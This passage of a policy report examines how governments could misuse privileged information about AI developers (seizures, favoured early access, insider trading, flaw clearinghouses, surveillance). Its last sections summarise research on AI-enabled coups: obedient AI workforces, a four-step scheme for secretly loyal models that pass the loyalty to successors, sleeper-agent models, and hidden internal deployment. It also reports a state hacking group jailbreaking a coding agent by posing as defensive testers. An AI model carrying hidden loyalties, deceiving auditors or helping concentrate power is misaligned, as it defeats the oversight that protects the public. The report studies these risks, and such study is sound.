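Registration gives the Chinese government information about chatbots, especially how they handle political subjects. But the government would keep most of its power over a developer without those filings, because it also influences the developer's licences, financing and much of its market. Privileged information mainly helps officials specify what they want changed.

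According to the Cairo Review, Beijing holds back from seizing AI companies because doing so could damage what makes them useful. Leading developers need ambitious engineers, commercial customers and freedom to experiment, and a lab that answered mainly to bureaucrats could lose its best researchers and fall behind. The Review expects harder measures if a developer became indispensable while resisting official guidance, if war threatened, or if an American rival crossed a dangerous threshold first. Even then, it expects the government to compel access and tighten licences before formally expropriating a company.

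### Would a seizure work?

How hard it is for a government to take control of a model depends on whether it wants to stop the model, copy it or keep improving it. Stopping it is easiest. Officials can order the company to shut it down, as they did in June, or switch off the computers that run it if they know where those are. To use a copy, they would need the weights, the software around them and enough suitable chips, many of which belong to cloud companies rather than the developer. A copy would not stay at the frontier for long, but a few months might be enough for an intelligence agency to break into foreign networks.

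The government would need the people who built the model in order to keep improving it. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board reinstated him within five days. The episode shows that a frontier developer may be worth little to someone who controls it legally but has lost its staff. It does not prove that the employees would leave a government-run lab, because they had a well-paid alternative and wanted their chief executive back. The government could restrict what employees told foreign employers, but it could not ordinarily force them to do good research.

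A government might know more about some AI researchers than their employer does, because people who apply for security clearances must tell it about their debts, foreign contacts and past drug use. Officials could abuse these records to pressure individual researchers, though the government doesn't collect such information through AI testing.

Some government takeovers have worked. President Wilson put the railways under federal control in December 1917, after wartime traffic overwhelmed them. Congress guaranteed the owners an income based on past earnings, most managers and workers stayed in their jobs, and the companies got their lines back in 1920. But running trains relied on settled methods and on equipment that would remain even if staff left. Much of a frontier developer's know-how is judgement about which experiments to run and how to rescue a failing training run, and nobody has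 written all of it down.

AI may weaken the protection that companies get from their scientists' ability to quit. Anthropic warned in June that its systems might soon be able to improve themselves without human oversight. If models can do most of the research, a government that seizes the weights and computers will lose less when the scientists leave. Officials would also have a stronger motive to act quickly, because the leading company could soon be too far ahead for anyone to catch. They would most likely learn of that lead through early testing, so privileged information could contribute most to a seizure in this situation.

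For now, the government depends too heavily on the developers to take one over lightly. The Cairo Review reports that Anthropic engineers work inside the NSA on cyber operations, and the agency could lose their help in a hostile takeover. A takeover would also give every other developer a reason to share less with the government.

### The case for a public project

The most ambitious proposal is for the government to bring frontier research into one national project. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Earlier that year Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in the essay *Situational Awareness* that the government would take charge of such an effort by 2027 or 2028.

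There are serious arguments for government control or ownership of AI companies. A start-up would struggle to protect its model weights from a foreign intelligence service, while a government can build secure facilities and investigate spies. Competing companies may also rush their tests because each fears that another will launch first. A single project could stop for six months to fix a problem without losing customers. It could also give decisions about extremely powerful systems to people whom voters can remove, and let the public keep the profits. If the United States and China ever agreed to limit AI development, each would find it easier to hold one laboratory to the agreement than several competing companies.

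The Manhattan Project was less secure than its reputation suggests. Klaus Fuchs, one of its physicists, passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union. The project also had a well-defined goal and many scientists who joined because they feared a German bomb. A national AI project would have to absorb companies with paying customers around the world, and would leave the country with one research strategy instead of several. It would end the race between American companies but might speed up the one with China. The Cairo Review observes that the United States and China each already tend to see closer ties between the other's government and its AI developers as preparation for war.

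A merger would also remove an existing check. Government testers now examine models that somebody else built, and a company can dispute their findings in public or in court. In a single project, the same leaders would build the model, judge its safety and decide how to use it, and they might use it to take power. A strong case for the project therefore has to include outside inspectors and a legislature that can see classified results.

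The government could instead build a smaller public laboratory alongside the companies. The laboratory could train models for science and defence and give officials enough expertise to question what developers tell them. It would probably lag behind the frontier, because the companies can pay more and already have the chips. But a government with some capacity of its own would have less reason to seize a company's, and developers could more easily refuse unreasonable demands.

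## Favouring allied firms and gaining partisan advantage

Officials can profit from what they know about AI companies without owning any of them. They can let a friendly business use a powerful model before its competitors, approve one developer's launch before a rival's, or tip off an investor before the news is public. Since June 2026, the White House has influenced who gets early access to some models, and several people close to the administration have held investments in AI companies. There is no public evidence that anyone has used privileged information about a model to reward an ally.

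### Who gets a model first

Early access is most valuable when a model is good at finding software flaws. A bank that gets such a model early can spend weeks repairing its systems, while a rival without it risks attackers finding its flaws first. The length of the head start varies. GPT-5.6 was in limited preview for about 12 days, but about two months passed between Anthropic's limited release of Mythos in April and its public release of a comparable model in June.

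At first, developers chose who got this advantage. Anthropic ran Project Glasswing, whose partners included Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, and OpenAI had a similar programme called Daybreak. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two anonymous sources who said the White House had taken over that choice. CNBC also reported, citing one source, that future rollouts would need explicit government approval of each partner. The approvals would come through Gold Eagle, the government's new clearinghouse for software flaws.

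A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases and that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". This matches the voluntary terms of the June executive order, but it fits less well with the case of GPT-5.6. Gold reported in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* that the White House wanted the model limited to "government-approved partners". OpenAI said publicly that it had told the government who the partners were, and the records the White House is withholding include messages naming partners it had cleared. The denial may still be true in the narrow sense that a company could refuse to cooperate.

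Someone still has to choose who gets early access. A limited release gives defenders time before attackers get the same tool, but it fails if the list is long enough to include a careless or dishonest user. The government may know things that a developer does not, such as which water companies foreign hackers are already probing. Developers also have their own interests. CNBC noted that their early users often included major corporate customers, so a small hospital might do better if the White House chose.

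Publishing only the names of approved partners would not be enough to expose favouritism, because a list of banks, utilities and software companies looks sensible whoever draws it up. Comparing approvals with refusals would reveal more. Suppose that 25 of 100 applicants have ties to the president, and officials approve 20 of those 25 (80 percent) but only 20 of the other 75 (27 percent). An auditor should investigate the difference, although the first group might simply contain more defence contractors. Outsiders can't make even this rough comparison while the White House keeps both the names and the criteria secret.

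### American testers before British ones

Governments also compete for early access. In September, the Office of the National Cyber Director asked that new models be kept from British testers until American agencies had tested them, according to a Politico report relayed by Stan in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). A senior official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 to American organisations without giving it to the UK institute.

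On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) called the reversal a big win for Britain. Developers may now share models with the institute before release without displeasing the administration.

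Testing a model first mainly gives the United States time. American agencies could patch their networks while British agencies were still running the same software unpatched. For a few weeks, the US government might also be the only one that knew how dangerous a new model was, and it could offer allies that knowledge in return for something. There is no public evidence that it tried to make such a trade. Governments ordinarily protect their own systems first, and doing so fits the stated purpose of the testing.

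The policy also had drawbacks for Americans. The British institute is much better funded than CAISI, and without its testers fewer people look for weaknesses in models before launch. The institute is also one of the few outside bodies that could contradict American officials if they exaggerated a danger to hold back a company they disliked.

Privileged information played little part in the request. The White House needed influence over the companies, which it had, but it did not need to know anything about a particular model to ask for American testers to go first.

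### A trusted partner in an election

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress suggests that the secret rules might permit a partisan use of the trusted-partner list. Before an election, the White House could approve the Republican National Committee, leave out the Democratic National Committee, and tell nobody. Conner does not claim that this has happened.

The Republicans' biggest advantage would probably be in security. Russian intelligence officers broke into the Democratic committee's network in 2016, and its stolen emails became public during the campaign. With a model like Mythos, Republican staff could find and fix weaknesses in their email systems and donor databases, while the Democrats faced the same hackers without it. The advantage in writing advertisements or analysing voters would be smaller, because the Democrats could use the previous generation of models, which already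 do both well. A head start of twelve days would barely affect a campaign, but two months would cover the whole voting period, since states begin sending ballots to overseas voters about 45 days before a federal election.

Officials could defend approving only one party's committee as a way to protect elections from hackers, but any reason for protecting one party's network applies equally to the other's. The simplest fair rule is to approve both committees or neither.

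The developer would have to open the account for the scheme to work, and its employees might tell a reporter. Officials could reduce that risk by approving a data company that works only for Republican campaigns and calling it a cybersecurity partner. Anthropic or OpenAI could have done something similar for either party when they chose their own partners. But one developer cannot stop its competitors from helping the other party, while the White House may be able to influence every developer's list of partners at once.

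Even without a testing programme, a president could press a developer to help the president's party. Privileged information would make this easier, because the president would know early which model to ask for and when. An official list would make the favour harder to notice, because it would look like routine administration. But the abuse would still depend mainly on the president's power over the companies.

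### Holding back a rival's launch

Conner also imagines a president who restricts one company's new model while a competitor's goes on sale, perhaps one in which the president's family has invested. Even with a short delay, a developer could lose customers who are about to sign long contracts. Privileged information would matter more here, because officials who knew both companies' launch dates could time the restriction to do the most damage.

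The events of June are evidence against a plan to help OpenAI. While Anthropic's best models were offline, officials could have sent its customers to OpenAI by letting GPT-5.6 launch immediately. They held it back instead, and Fable 5 returned about a week before GPT-5.6 was broadly released. This doesn't rule out a favour to a third company.

A general rule can also favour some companies without naming them. In August, TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026), citing Axios, reported that the government's security review would cover only models that developers keep tightly under their control, such as those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta and Nvidia would avoid the delay of a review for any open models they released. Officials may have reasoned that American open models were weaker and so less urgent to review. But nobody can withdraw an open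 model once people have copied it, which is a reason to review open models more carefully if they catch up with closed ones.

Foreign developers do not have to wait for the US government. When the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July, CNBC judged that it had largely caught up with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. A government that delays all American models equally may still help their Chinese competitors.

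### xAI and the Pentagon

The most detailed claims of favouritism concern Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave it a contract worth up to $200 million, the same maximum as Anthropic's. A year later, four Democrats in Congress complained in a *Letter to DoD IG re Corruption in Pentagon Awards Process* (2026), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, that officials had added xAI to the list of recipients unexpectedly and despite concerns at the NSA. They wrote that Emil Michael, the under secretary who later clashed with Anthropic, oversaw the Pentagon's AI work at the time and owned xAI shares worth between $500,000 and $1 million.

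The government's ethics office ordered Michael to sell the shares. According to the four Democrats, he sold them late and made a profit of $24 million. Officials disclose their holdings in broad bands, so that figure is probably the most he could have made.

If these facts are right, Michael had a conflict of interest. They do not show that Michael chose xAI, or that the contract caused the rise in xAI's value, since investors were bidding up other AI companies too. The letter gives no date for the sale, so it is unclear whether Michael still owned the shares while negotiating with Anthropic, an xAI competitor. According to Fortune (2026), Michael contacted OpenAI after those talks failed, and OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon. OpenAI, like xAI, therefore stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion.

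Michael still has influence over developers. The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate* describes him as a member of the president's Super Intelligence Force.

In March 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026) also objected that the Pentagon had given xAI's chatbot, Grok, access to classified systems, reportedly ignoring concerns at the NSA and the General Services Administration, which manages much federal purchasing. The Pentagon had an ordinary reason to want more suppliers, since it was trying to reduce its dependence on Claude. But if officials did favour xAI, they disregarded privileged information from government reviewers that weighed against the decision, and publishing some of it might have made the decision harder to defend.

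### Trading on what officials know

Investors would pay to know that a model will launch next week, or that the government is about to block one. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are publicly traded and own parts of frontier developers. People can also bet on release dates in prediction markets. Someone with advance warning of the June shutdown could have made a lot of money on the Chinese developer whose shares rose afterwards, though there is no public evidence that anyone did.

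Drug regulation offers a close precedent. Cheng Yi Liang, a chemist at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), used confidential information about drug approvals to trade shares before the agency announced its decisions. Liang made more than $3.7 million, and in 2012 a court sentenced him to five years in prison. An official who sees AI models before release could be tempted in the same way.

Leaks to other people can be harder to punish. In *United States v. Blaszczak*, prosecutors accused an employee of the federal agency that runs Medicare of revealing planned payment changes to a consultant, who passed them to hedge fund traders. A jury convicted all four defendants on some charges, but an appeals court overturned the convictions in 2022 because the agency's unannounced plans were not "property" under the laws that prosecutors had used. A plan to block an AI model might not count as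 property either. Ordinary insider-trading law could still apply, but prosecutors would usually have to prove that the official leaked for some personal benefit.

Some Democrats suspect that leaks partly explain the success of 1789 Capital, an investment firm that made Donald Trump Jr. a partner days after the 2024 election. BNN Bloomberg (2025) reported that the firm had invested in the AI companies xAI and Perplexity and in Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. In a letter to the firm, Raskin (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, wrote that its assets had grown from about $150 million to more than $3 billion. He accused it of profiting from political influence, advance knowledge of government decisions, or both, and demanded its records.

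The timing of the deals Raskin describes is mixed evidence. The firm bought into the e-cigarette maker Juul in March 2025, four months before the FDA authorised five of Juul's products. A tip-off would explain that timing, but so would a guess that the new administration would be kinder to the industry. A major army contract for the defence company Anduril came before the public reports of 1789's investment in it. Raskin and Warren both cite a remark by Trump that his children have "inside information" in "almost anything they do", but the remark is too general to identify a leak. In their letters, neither alleges that anyone traded on the results of an AI test.

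The main criminal law on conflicts of interest would not easily apply to this situation. It bars officials from taking part in decisions that affect their own finances or those of a spouse or minor child, but it exempts the president and vice president and does not cover the investments of adult children.

A spouse's shares count towards an official's conflicts of interest. Free Press Journal's *Podcaster Katie Miller Vilified ChatGPT For Nine Months* reported that Miller, who is married to the White House aide Stephen Miller, held up to $1 million in xAI stock while posting criticism of rival chatbots. She denied that anyone had paid her for the posts or that money had motivated them. Her holding would be a reason for her husband to stay out of decisions about xAI, but it is not evidence that either of them used government information.

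Investigators would need trading and communication records to tell whether anyone leaked information. Warren and her colleagues asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate whether officials had shared non-public information with investors before announcing awards. They said the inspector general had declined four of their earlier requests on other subjects. To investigate leaks from AI testing, an investigator would also need to know who had seen each result and launch date, and when. That list could be long, since several agencies can join CAISI's tests.

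## Using AI capabilities and security flaws against rivals and citizens

An official who leaks a launch date mostly harms investors, but secret knowledge of a software flaw can cause much wider damage. Whoever has it can break into computers running that software until their owners install a patch. Attackers especially value "zero-days", flaws they can exploit before a patch exists. A good report to the software's maker explains where a flaw is and how to trigger it, which is also what an attacker needs to know.

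Knowledge of security flaws quickly loses its value as software makers patch them. In *Sleight of hand*, a study for the Atlantic Council think tank, Cary and Del Rosso (2023) cite an estimate that flaws reported in 2018 and 2019 took about nine days to patch. An intelligence agency therefore needs a steady supply of new ones. AI may now be keeping flaws useful for longer, because models find them faster than people can repair them. Katie Moussouris, an expert on reporting flaws, wrote in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* that software makers had patched only 97 of the nearly 1,600 valid flaws Anthropic had reported.

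Tests of a model's hacking ability can also help attackers. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI tested Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model, on a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to cross. Woodward and Rogoyski report in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) that it crossed the whole network in one of ten attempts. The strongest closed models, with their safeguards switched off, succeeded six or seven times. Besides warning potential targets such as banks, these scores can help an intelligence agency choose which model to use.

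But spies can also find this out by experiment. In 2025 Anthropic caught a Chinese state-sponsored group using its commercial coding agent to try to break into about 30 organisations. The hackers told the agent that it was doing defensive testing, and it carried out an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. They had no help from a government testing office, and a few of the break-ins succeeded.

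### China's 48-hour rule

China offers the strongest precedent for turning safety reports into weapons. Since September 2021, companies doing business there have had to tell the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology about security flaws in their products within 48 hours of finding them. Researchers may not publish a flaw before a patch exists unless they coordinate with the maker and the ministry, and they may not publish code that shows how to exploit it. The reporting duty still applies, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide. In late 2021, Chinese regulators suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business because it failed to report a serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used open-source software tool.

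The ministry must pass the reports to the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, and to China's national computer emergency team. Cary and Del Rosso found that the emergency team shares its database with organisations with ties to hacking. One is an office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. Another is Topsec, an army contractor connected to the hack of the American health insurer Anthem. The Ministry of Public Security also hacks targets inside China, so the rule may help the police spy on citizens.

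Dakota Cary told The Record that an American equivalent would require every company and researcher to report flaws to CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency. The CIA and NSA would then become partners in CISA's database.

China's Foreign Ministry says the rule is meant to stop flaws from leaking, and that it supports reporting them directly to the maker, even a foreign one, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The system probably has some defensive value, because security companies that see a report early can learn to detect attacks before a patch exists. Cary and Del Rosso think this likely improves China's defences.

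Some makers, however, don't seem to be getting the reports. The emergency team used to publish a few hundred flaws a year in industrial control systems, which run equipment in places such as power stations, but in 2022 it published ten. If the ministry had told the makers about the rest, those flaws should have appeared in the database as the makers released patches. One foreign company told the researchers that it was submitting flaws in its products but receiving no reports of those that others had found.

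Microsoft wrote in 2022 that the growing use of zero-days by China-based groups "likely reflects" the rule's first full year, according to SecurityWeek. Cimpanu (2022), in *Microsoft says Chinese APTs used the most zero-days last year*, doubted this explanation. Microsoft had listed five possible examples, but attackers had found serious flaws in the same products for years, and Chinese agencies could also buy flaws from contractors. Hackers were already using one of the five, a flaw in the file-transfer program Serv-U, in July 2021, before the rule took effect.

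Later counts do not settle the question. *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Google's annual review (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), attributed 12 zero-days to Chinese espionage groups in 2023, five in 2024 and at least 10 in 2025. Numbers this small can double by chance, and they exclude undetected attacks. *China’s Zero-Day Pipeline*, by the security company Recorded Future, suggests that the drop after 2023 may mean China is saving its best flaws for a crisis. That is possible, but no count could disprove the theory if a rise is taken as evidence that China is using the reports and a fall as evidence that it is hoarding them.

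The older evidence is better. In 2017, the company's researchers compared a flaw database run by the Ministry of State Security with its American equivalent and concluded that the ministry had delayed publishing serious flaws while it assessed them for its own use. They later found that someone had altered the publication dates of at least 267 flaws, which hid the delays, according to iTnews' *China delayed flaw notification to exploit them*.

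That database ran on voluntary reports, so Chinese intelligence already knew of many security flaws before 2021. It still has other sources, including a separate scheme that requires 151 security companies to supply the Ministry of State Security with a combined total of at least 1,955 flaws a year, 141 of them critical. The 48-hour rule adds flaws that companies used to keep to themselves until they had repaired them. The rule is good evidence that a government can use a reporting duty to supply its spies, but much weaker evidence that attacks increased as a result.

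### Flaws that Washington keeps

The United States also keeps some security flaws secret so its own hackers can use them, though it has no general law requiring companies to report flaws. Until 2010, its agencies had no common procedure for deciding which ones to disclose. Earlier in the 2000s, the director of the NSA made the decision, according to *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*.

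When a US agency learns of a new software flaw, several agencies now decide together whether to disclose it, through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. They weigh the flaw's value for spying against the danger to everyone who uses the software. The White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* gives priority to disclosure unless the government has an overriding need to use the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security.

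The process rests on presidential policy, so a president can change it without Congress. A confidentiality agreement with a company or a foreign partner can also prevent disclosure. The government reported disclosing 39 flaws in 2023 but did not say how many it had kept secret. The number may be small. According to Fortune (2016), the scholar Jason Healey estimated that year that the NSA held only dozens.

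Even one security flaw that a government keeps secret can cause enormous damage. The NSA reportedly used EternalBlue, a tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows, for more than five years without telling Microsoft. In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began leaking hacking tools linked to the NSA. eWeek's *Should Leaked Exploits Be Revealed by the NSA?* reported that the group wanted a million bitcoin, then worth about $580 million, to unlock the main collection. The NSA eventually warned Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017, and the group published EternalBlue a month later. In May, North Korean hackers used it to spread the WannaCry ransomware, which locked more than 200,000 computers around the world and disrupted hospitals across England. Many victims had not installed the patch.

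EternalBlue caused harm because the NSA kept a dangerous secret where thieves could get it. No company had told the NSA about the flaw in confidence, so this was not a misuse of privileged information in this report's sense. But a government store of flaws that companies had reported for repair would carry the same risk.

### Who sees the flaws in Gold Eagle?

Gold Eagle, the federal clearinghouse for software flaws, began work in July 2026. It removes duplicate reports and ranks the rest by urgency. According to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), the reports arrive through VINCE, a system run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, whose analysts can then work with the software's maker on a fix.

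The White House (2026) named the Department of War among the Treasury's partners in the project, and under the June order the department takes part through the director of the NSA. The NSA, which breaks into foreign networks, therefore helped set up a programme that collects unrepaired flaws. This is uncomfortably close to Cary's American version of the Chinese system. The administration did not explain at the launch how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). The administration has not said publicly whether NSA staff can read individual reports.

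Gold Eagle is voluntary, which is an important difference from China. Researchers can report a flaw straight to the maker, and most of them probably will. An agency that held back a report could not stop the person who found the flaw from telling the maker or publishing it.

CISA handles disclosure through its existing programme. According to its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*, CISA aims to publish at the same time as the maker and whoever reported the flaw. If the maker does not respond, CISA may publish as early as 45 days after first trying to contact it. These rules are a reasonable protection against a flaw being left unpublished, but they do not stop another agency from exploiting it before publication.

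The restrictions on keeping or using a flaw are weaker. The June order requires the government to accept "appropriate" limits on use and disclosure when developers lend it a model, but the order's paragraph on the clearinghouse contains no such requirement. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 partly fills the gap. It lets federal agencies use the threat information that companies volunteer only for cybersecurity and a few other purposes, such as preventing deaths. But the law firm Wiley Rein warned in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) that the Act was due to expire on 30 September, and advised companies to check whether it covered everything they did with Gold Eagle. The administration could settle much of this by publishing a rule that no agency may exploit a flaw reported for repair.

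Outside hackers are a danger too. Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that hackers would rather "hit the bug jackpot all in one place" than break into a thousand software projects. On 1 December, financial regulators defended their security practices to Congress after a breach of a Treasury system (Bracken, 2026, *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*). There is no public evidence that the breach reached Gold Eagle, or that any agency has exploited a flaw reported there.

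### Why defenders want governments to share

Large banks can afford their own security teams and early access to the best models, but a town's water company usually can't. Bob Costello, a former chief information officer at CISA, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that sharing through the government could "level the playing field" for small operators. They need help because AI is also making attacks easier. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), from the congressional watchdog GAO, describes an unskilled attacker who used several commercial AI services in February to break into devices with stolen passwords. But a clearinghouse would not have prevented that attack, because the devices had weak passwords and no second login check.

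Spies who watch foreign hackers give some of the best advice on which flaws to repair first, but they would also be the most tempted to keep a flaw secret so they can exploit it. Excluding the NSA from the clearinghouse would reduce that temptation, though defenders could lose some of the advice.

Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the AI security company Corridor, sees no need for a new federal clearinghouse. IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation and the security company Chainguard have started their own projects to coordinate repairs. Stamos would rather the government rebuild CISA, which already had the job of warning people about flaws before the administration cut its staff and froze many of its partnerships. CISA is also missing from the president's Super Intelligence Force, as Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing*.

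The case for sharing security flaws with the government is strongest when officials quickly pass them on to people who can fix them. This doesn't require an intelligence agency to keep the information for its own use. If companies even suspected the NSA of doing so, they might stop reporting flaws. Shane Barney, a former federal security official, told GovCIO that the lack of clear legal protections may already be making companies hesitate.

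### The NSA and Claude Mythos

News reports in 2026 said that the NSA was using Claude Mythos even though the Pentagon, its parent department, had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Cairo Review also described Anthropic engineers working inside the agency. In July, a senior White House official told reporters that Mythos would help find flaws for Gold Eagle, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. These reports do not show whether the NSA uses the model to protect American networks, attack foreign ones or both.

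Using the model to spy on a foreign government would not necessarily be misuse, since such spying is part of the NSA's job and Anthropic's terms for military users already allowed offensive cyber operations. The agency also would not need privileged information to do it if Anthropic supplied the model to it as an ordinary customer. The reports do give some reason to doubt the stated grounds for the supply-chain label.

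Anthropic reported that a preview of Mythos found critical flaws in every major operating system and web browser. If the NSA receives a stronger model under the June order up to 30 days before other trusted partners, it could spend that time looking for flaws that nobody else can find. The secret framework may forbid this, but outsiders can't check. Any flaws the agency found should go through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. But officials who disclosed 39 flaws in a year would struggle to weigh thousands one by one, and might have to let software make the first decision about which flaws the government keeps secret.

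### Surveillance at home

A government that wants to watch its citizens mainly needs data about them and a way to search it. American agencies can buy location records and other personal data from commercial brokers, often without the warrant they would need to demand the same data from a phone company. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* warns that AI could cut the cost of processing such data enough for officials to prosecute political enemies on an unprecedented scale. They could do this with an ordinary commercial model or a free open-weight one that no company can switch off.

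The table separates abuses that a government could carry out anyway from those that oversight of AI developers might make easier.

| Abuse | What officials need | What oversight might add |
|---|---|---|
| Searching purchased location records and social media for protesters | The data and a capable model | Almost nothing |
| Breaking into a critic's phone | An unpatched flaw or commercial spyware | A newly reported flaw, or early use of a model that finds them |
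| Making a model do surveillance work that its developer forbids | A different model, or a way around the safeguards | A confidential jailbreak, or a test version without safeguards |
| Finding out who asked a chatbot about a protest | The developer's account records | Names, if they appear in reports of misuse |
| Making chatbots avoid a political subject | Power over their developers | Test results showing which answers to change |

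Governments already have other ways to break into phones. In 2025, for the first time, Charrier and colleagues attributed more zero-days to companies that sell surveillance tools than to traditional state espionage groups. Spyware has also reached democracies. Cimpanu relayed a Greek newspaper's list of 33 people, including politicians and journalists, whom the government had allegedly targeted with a product called Predator. A secret flaw from a clearinghouse would save officials money and spare them from relying on a supplier who could expose them, but they could often break into phones without it.

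Reports of misuse are a more serious concern. Anthropic promised in June to tell the government quickly about significant patterns of misuse. If the company catches a user planning to attack a hospital, it has good reason to identify the account. But if an administration persuaded developers to treat organising an unlawful protest as misuse, it could learn the names of people it had no other way to find. Investigators can also obtain account records with a subpoena or a warrant, but then a company or a judge can object. There is no public evidence that the government has used misuse reports this way.

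NSPM-11, the June memorandum that also set new contract terms for AI suppliers, bars agencies from using advanced AI to "conduct unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" on US citizens, as quoted by Klare (2026) in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. The ban mostly covers surveillance that was already illegal or unauthorised, and it leaves the executive branch to decide what it has authorised and, often in secret, what it thinks the law allows.

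The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, made a related objection in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). NSPM-11 replaced a Biden memorandum whose accompanying framework prohibited some uses of AI and required extra checks on others, but the new memorandum has no comparable framework. EPIC also criticised NSPM-11's references to the rights of "American citizens", because constitutional protections also cover noncitizens in the country.

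The executive shares control over surveillance with Congress, which writes the laws, and with a special court, which must approve some kinds of spying inside the United States. But agencies generally don't need that court's permission to buy records from data brokers, so a ban on unlawful surveillance may not cover those purchases. Amodei's objection in the Pentagon dispute, that surveillance law had not caught up with AI, applies here too.

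## Concentrated power inside AI companies

The people who run AI companies, like government officials, could use powerful AI against the public. They see each new model first and may use it for months before anyone else knows what it can do. Private power concentration occurs when a few of them gain power that no outside institution can check. Government visibility into these companies is partly meant to reveal this early enough for someone to act.

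*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, describes the extreme case, an overthrow of the government. It considers AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. Today even a dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom can refuse to help. The paper argues that advanced AI could make their cooperation unnecessary through three "risk factors": AI workers who obey one leader, hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to decisive capabilities.

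### AI workers who obey one leader

In one of Forethought's scenarios, a developer builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to refuse legal but unethical requests, but managers argue that this would hurt productivity. The company's leaders then have an AI workforce that will carry out orders a human engineer might have questioned or leaked to a reporter.

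Power can become concentrated inside an AI company without anyone planning a coup. Managers want obedient software for ordinary commercial reasons, and a leader may only later realise that it could also help them seize power. OpenAI staff got Sam Altman reinstated in 2023 by threatening to quit, but a chief executive whose researchers were mostly AI systems would have little to fear from such a threat.

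### Hidden loyalties

A model with a hidden loyalty appears to serve its users while secretly working for someone else, like a spy. Forethought thinks the likeliest culprit is a senior executive of a leading AI company, who could proceed in four steps:

1. The executive replaces most of the company's researchers with obedient AI systems.
2. The executive orders those systems to make the next model secretly loyal.
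3. That model helps to build its successors and gives them the same loyalty.
4. The army or a ministry buys one of the successors, tests it, finds nothing wrong and puts it to work.

By the fourth step, the original tampering may have happened several generations earlier, so a buyer who inspects only the finished product is probably too late. The order in the second step might be legal, and then a model trained only to obey the law would carry it out.

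Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", experimental models that hide their goals until they can act on them. In 2025 Forethought judged that such deception was still basic and easy to discover. Tampering with a prominent model also took so much technical work that colleagues would probably notice, but automation would remove that protection. Methods for detecting hidden loyalties should improve too, but auditors may have weaker AI than the company they audit, or too little access to its training data.

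### Exclusive access and secret internal use

An excellent hacking model is more dangerous when one group has it long before anyone else than when everyone has it, because defenders could also use it to protect themselves. Forethought expects the number of leading developers to shrink as training costs rise, and the first company to automate its own research may pull far ahead of the others. Access may also narrow inside each company. Restricting a dangerous model to a few employees is a sensible precaution, but a chief executive could demand to be exempt from the restrictions and the monitoring.

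AI companies might stop releasing their best models. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, suggests that a company might gain far less from selling a model than from using it to expand from hundreds of AI researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions. Keeping the model in-house also stops competitors from learning from it. Companies already hold models back for limited periods. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it.

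An in-house model may also have fewer safeguards, because safeguards can reduce its abilities and there are no customers to protect. It may have access to the company's computers and source code, and may write the software for training its successor too quickly for people to review. A company could gain an enormous lead this way while outsiders saw only its older products. Stix and colleagues warn that the resulting power could disrupt democratic institutions, gradually or abruptly. They acknowledge that this is partly speculation, since companies publish little about their internal use of AI.

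The three risk factors also reinforce each other. Exclusive access to a model that excels at AI research would make it easier to create hidden loyalties. A secretly loyal model could then do its best work for its master and slightly worse work for everyone else, so the master would keep an advantage even after the model went on sale.

### What outsiders could see in 2026

Some of the best evidence about what happens inside a frontier developer comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Between August and October 2026, Anthropic let METR study its internal data and interview its staff. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that AI's help with the research explained much of the speedup.

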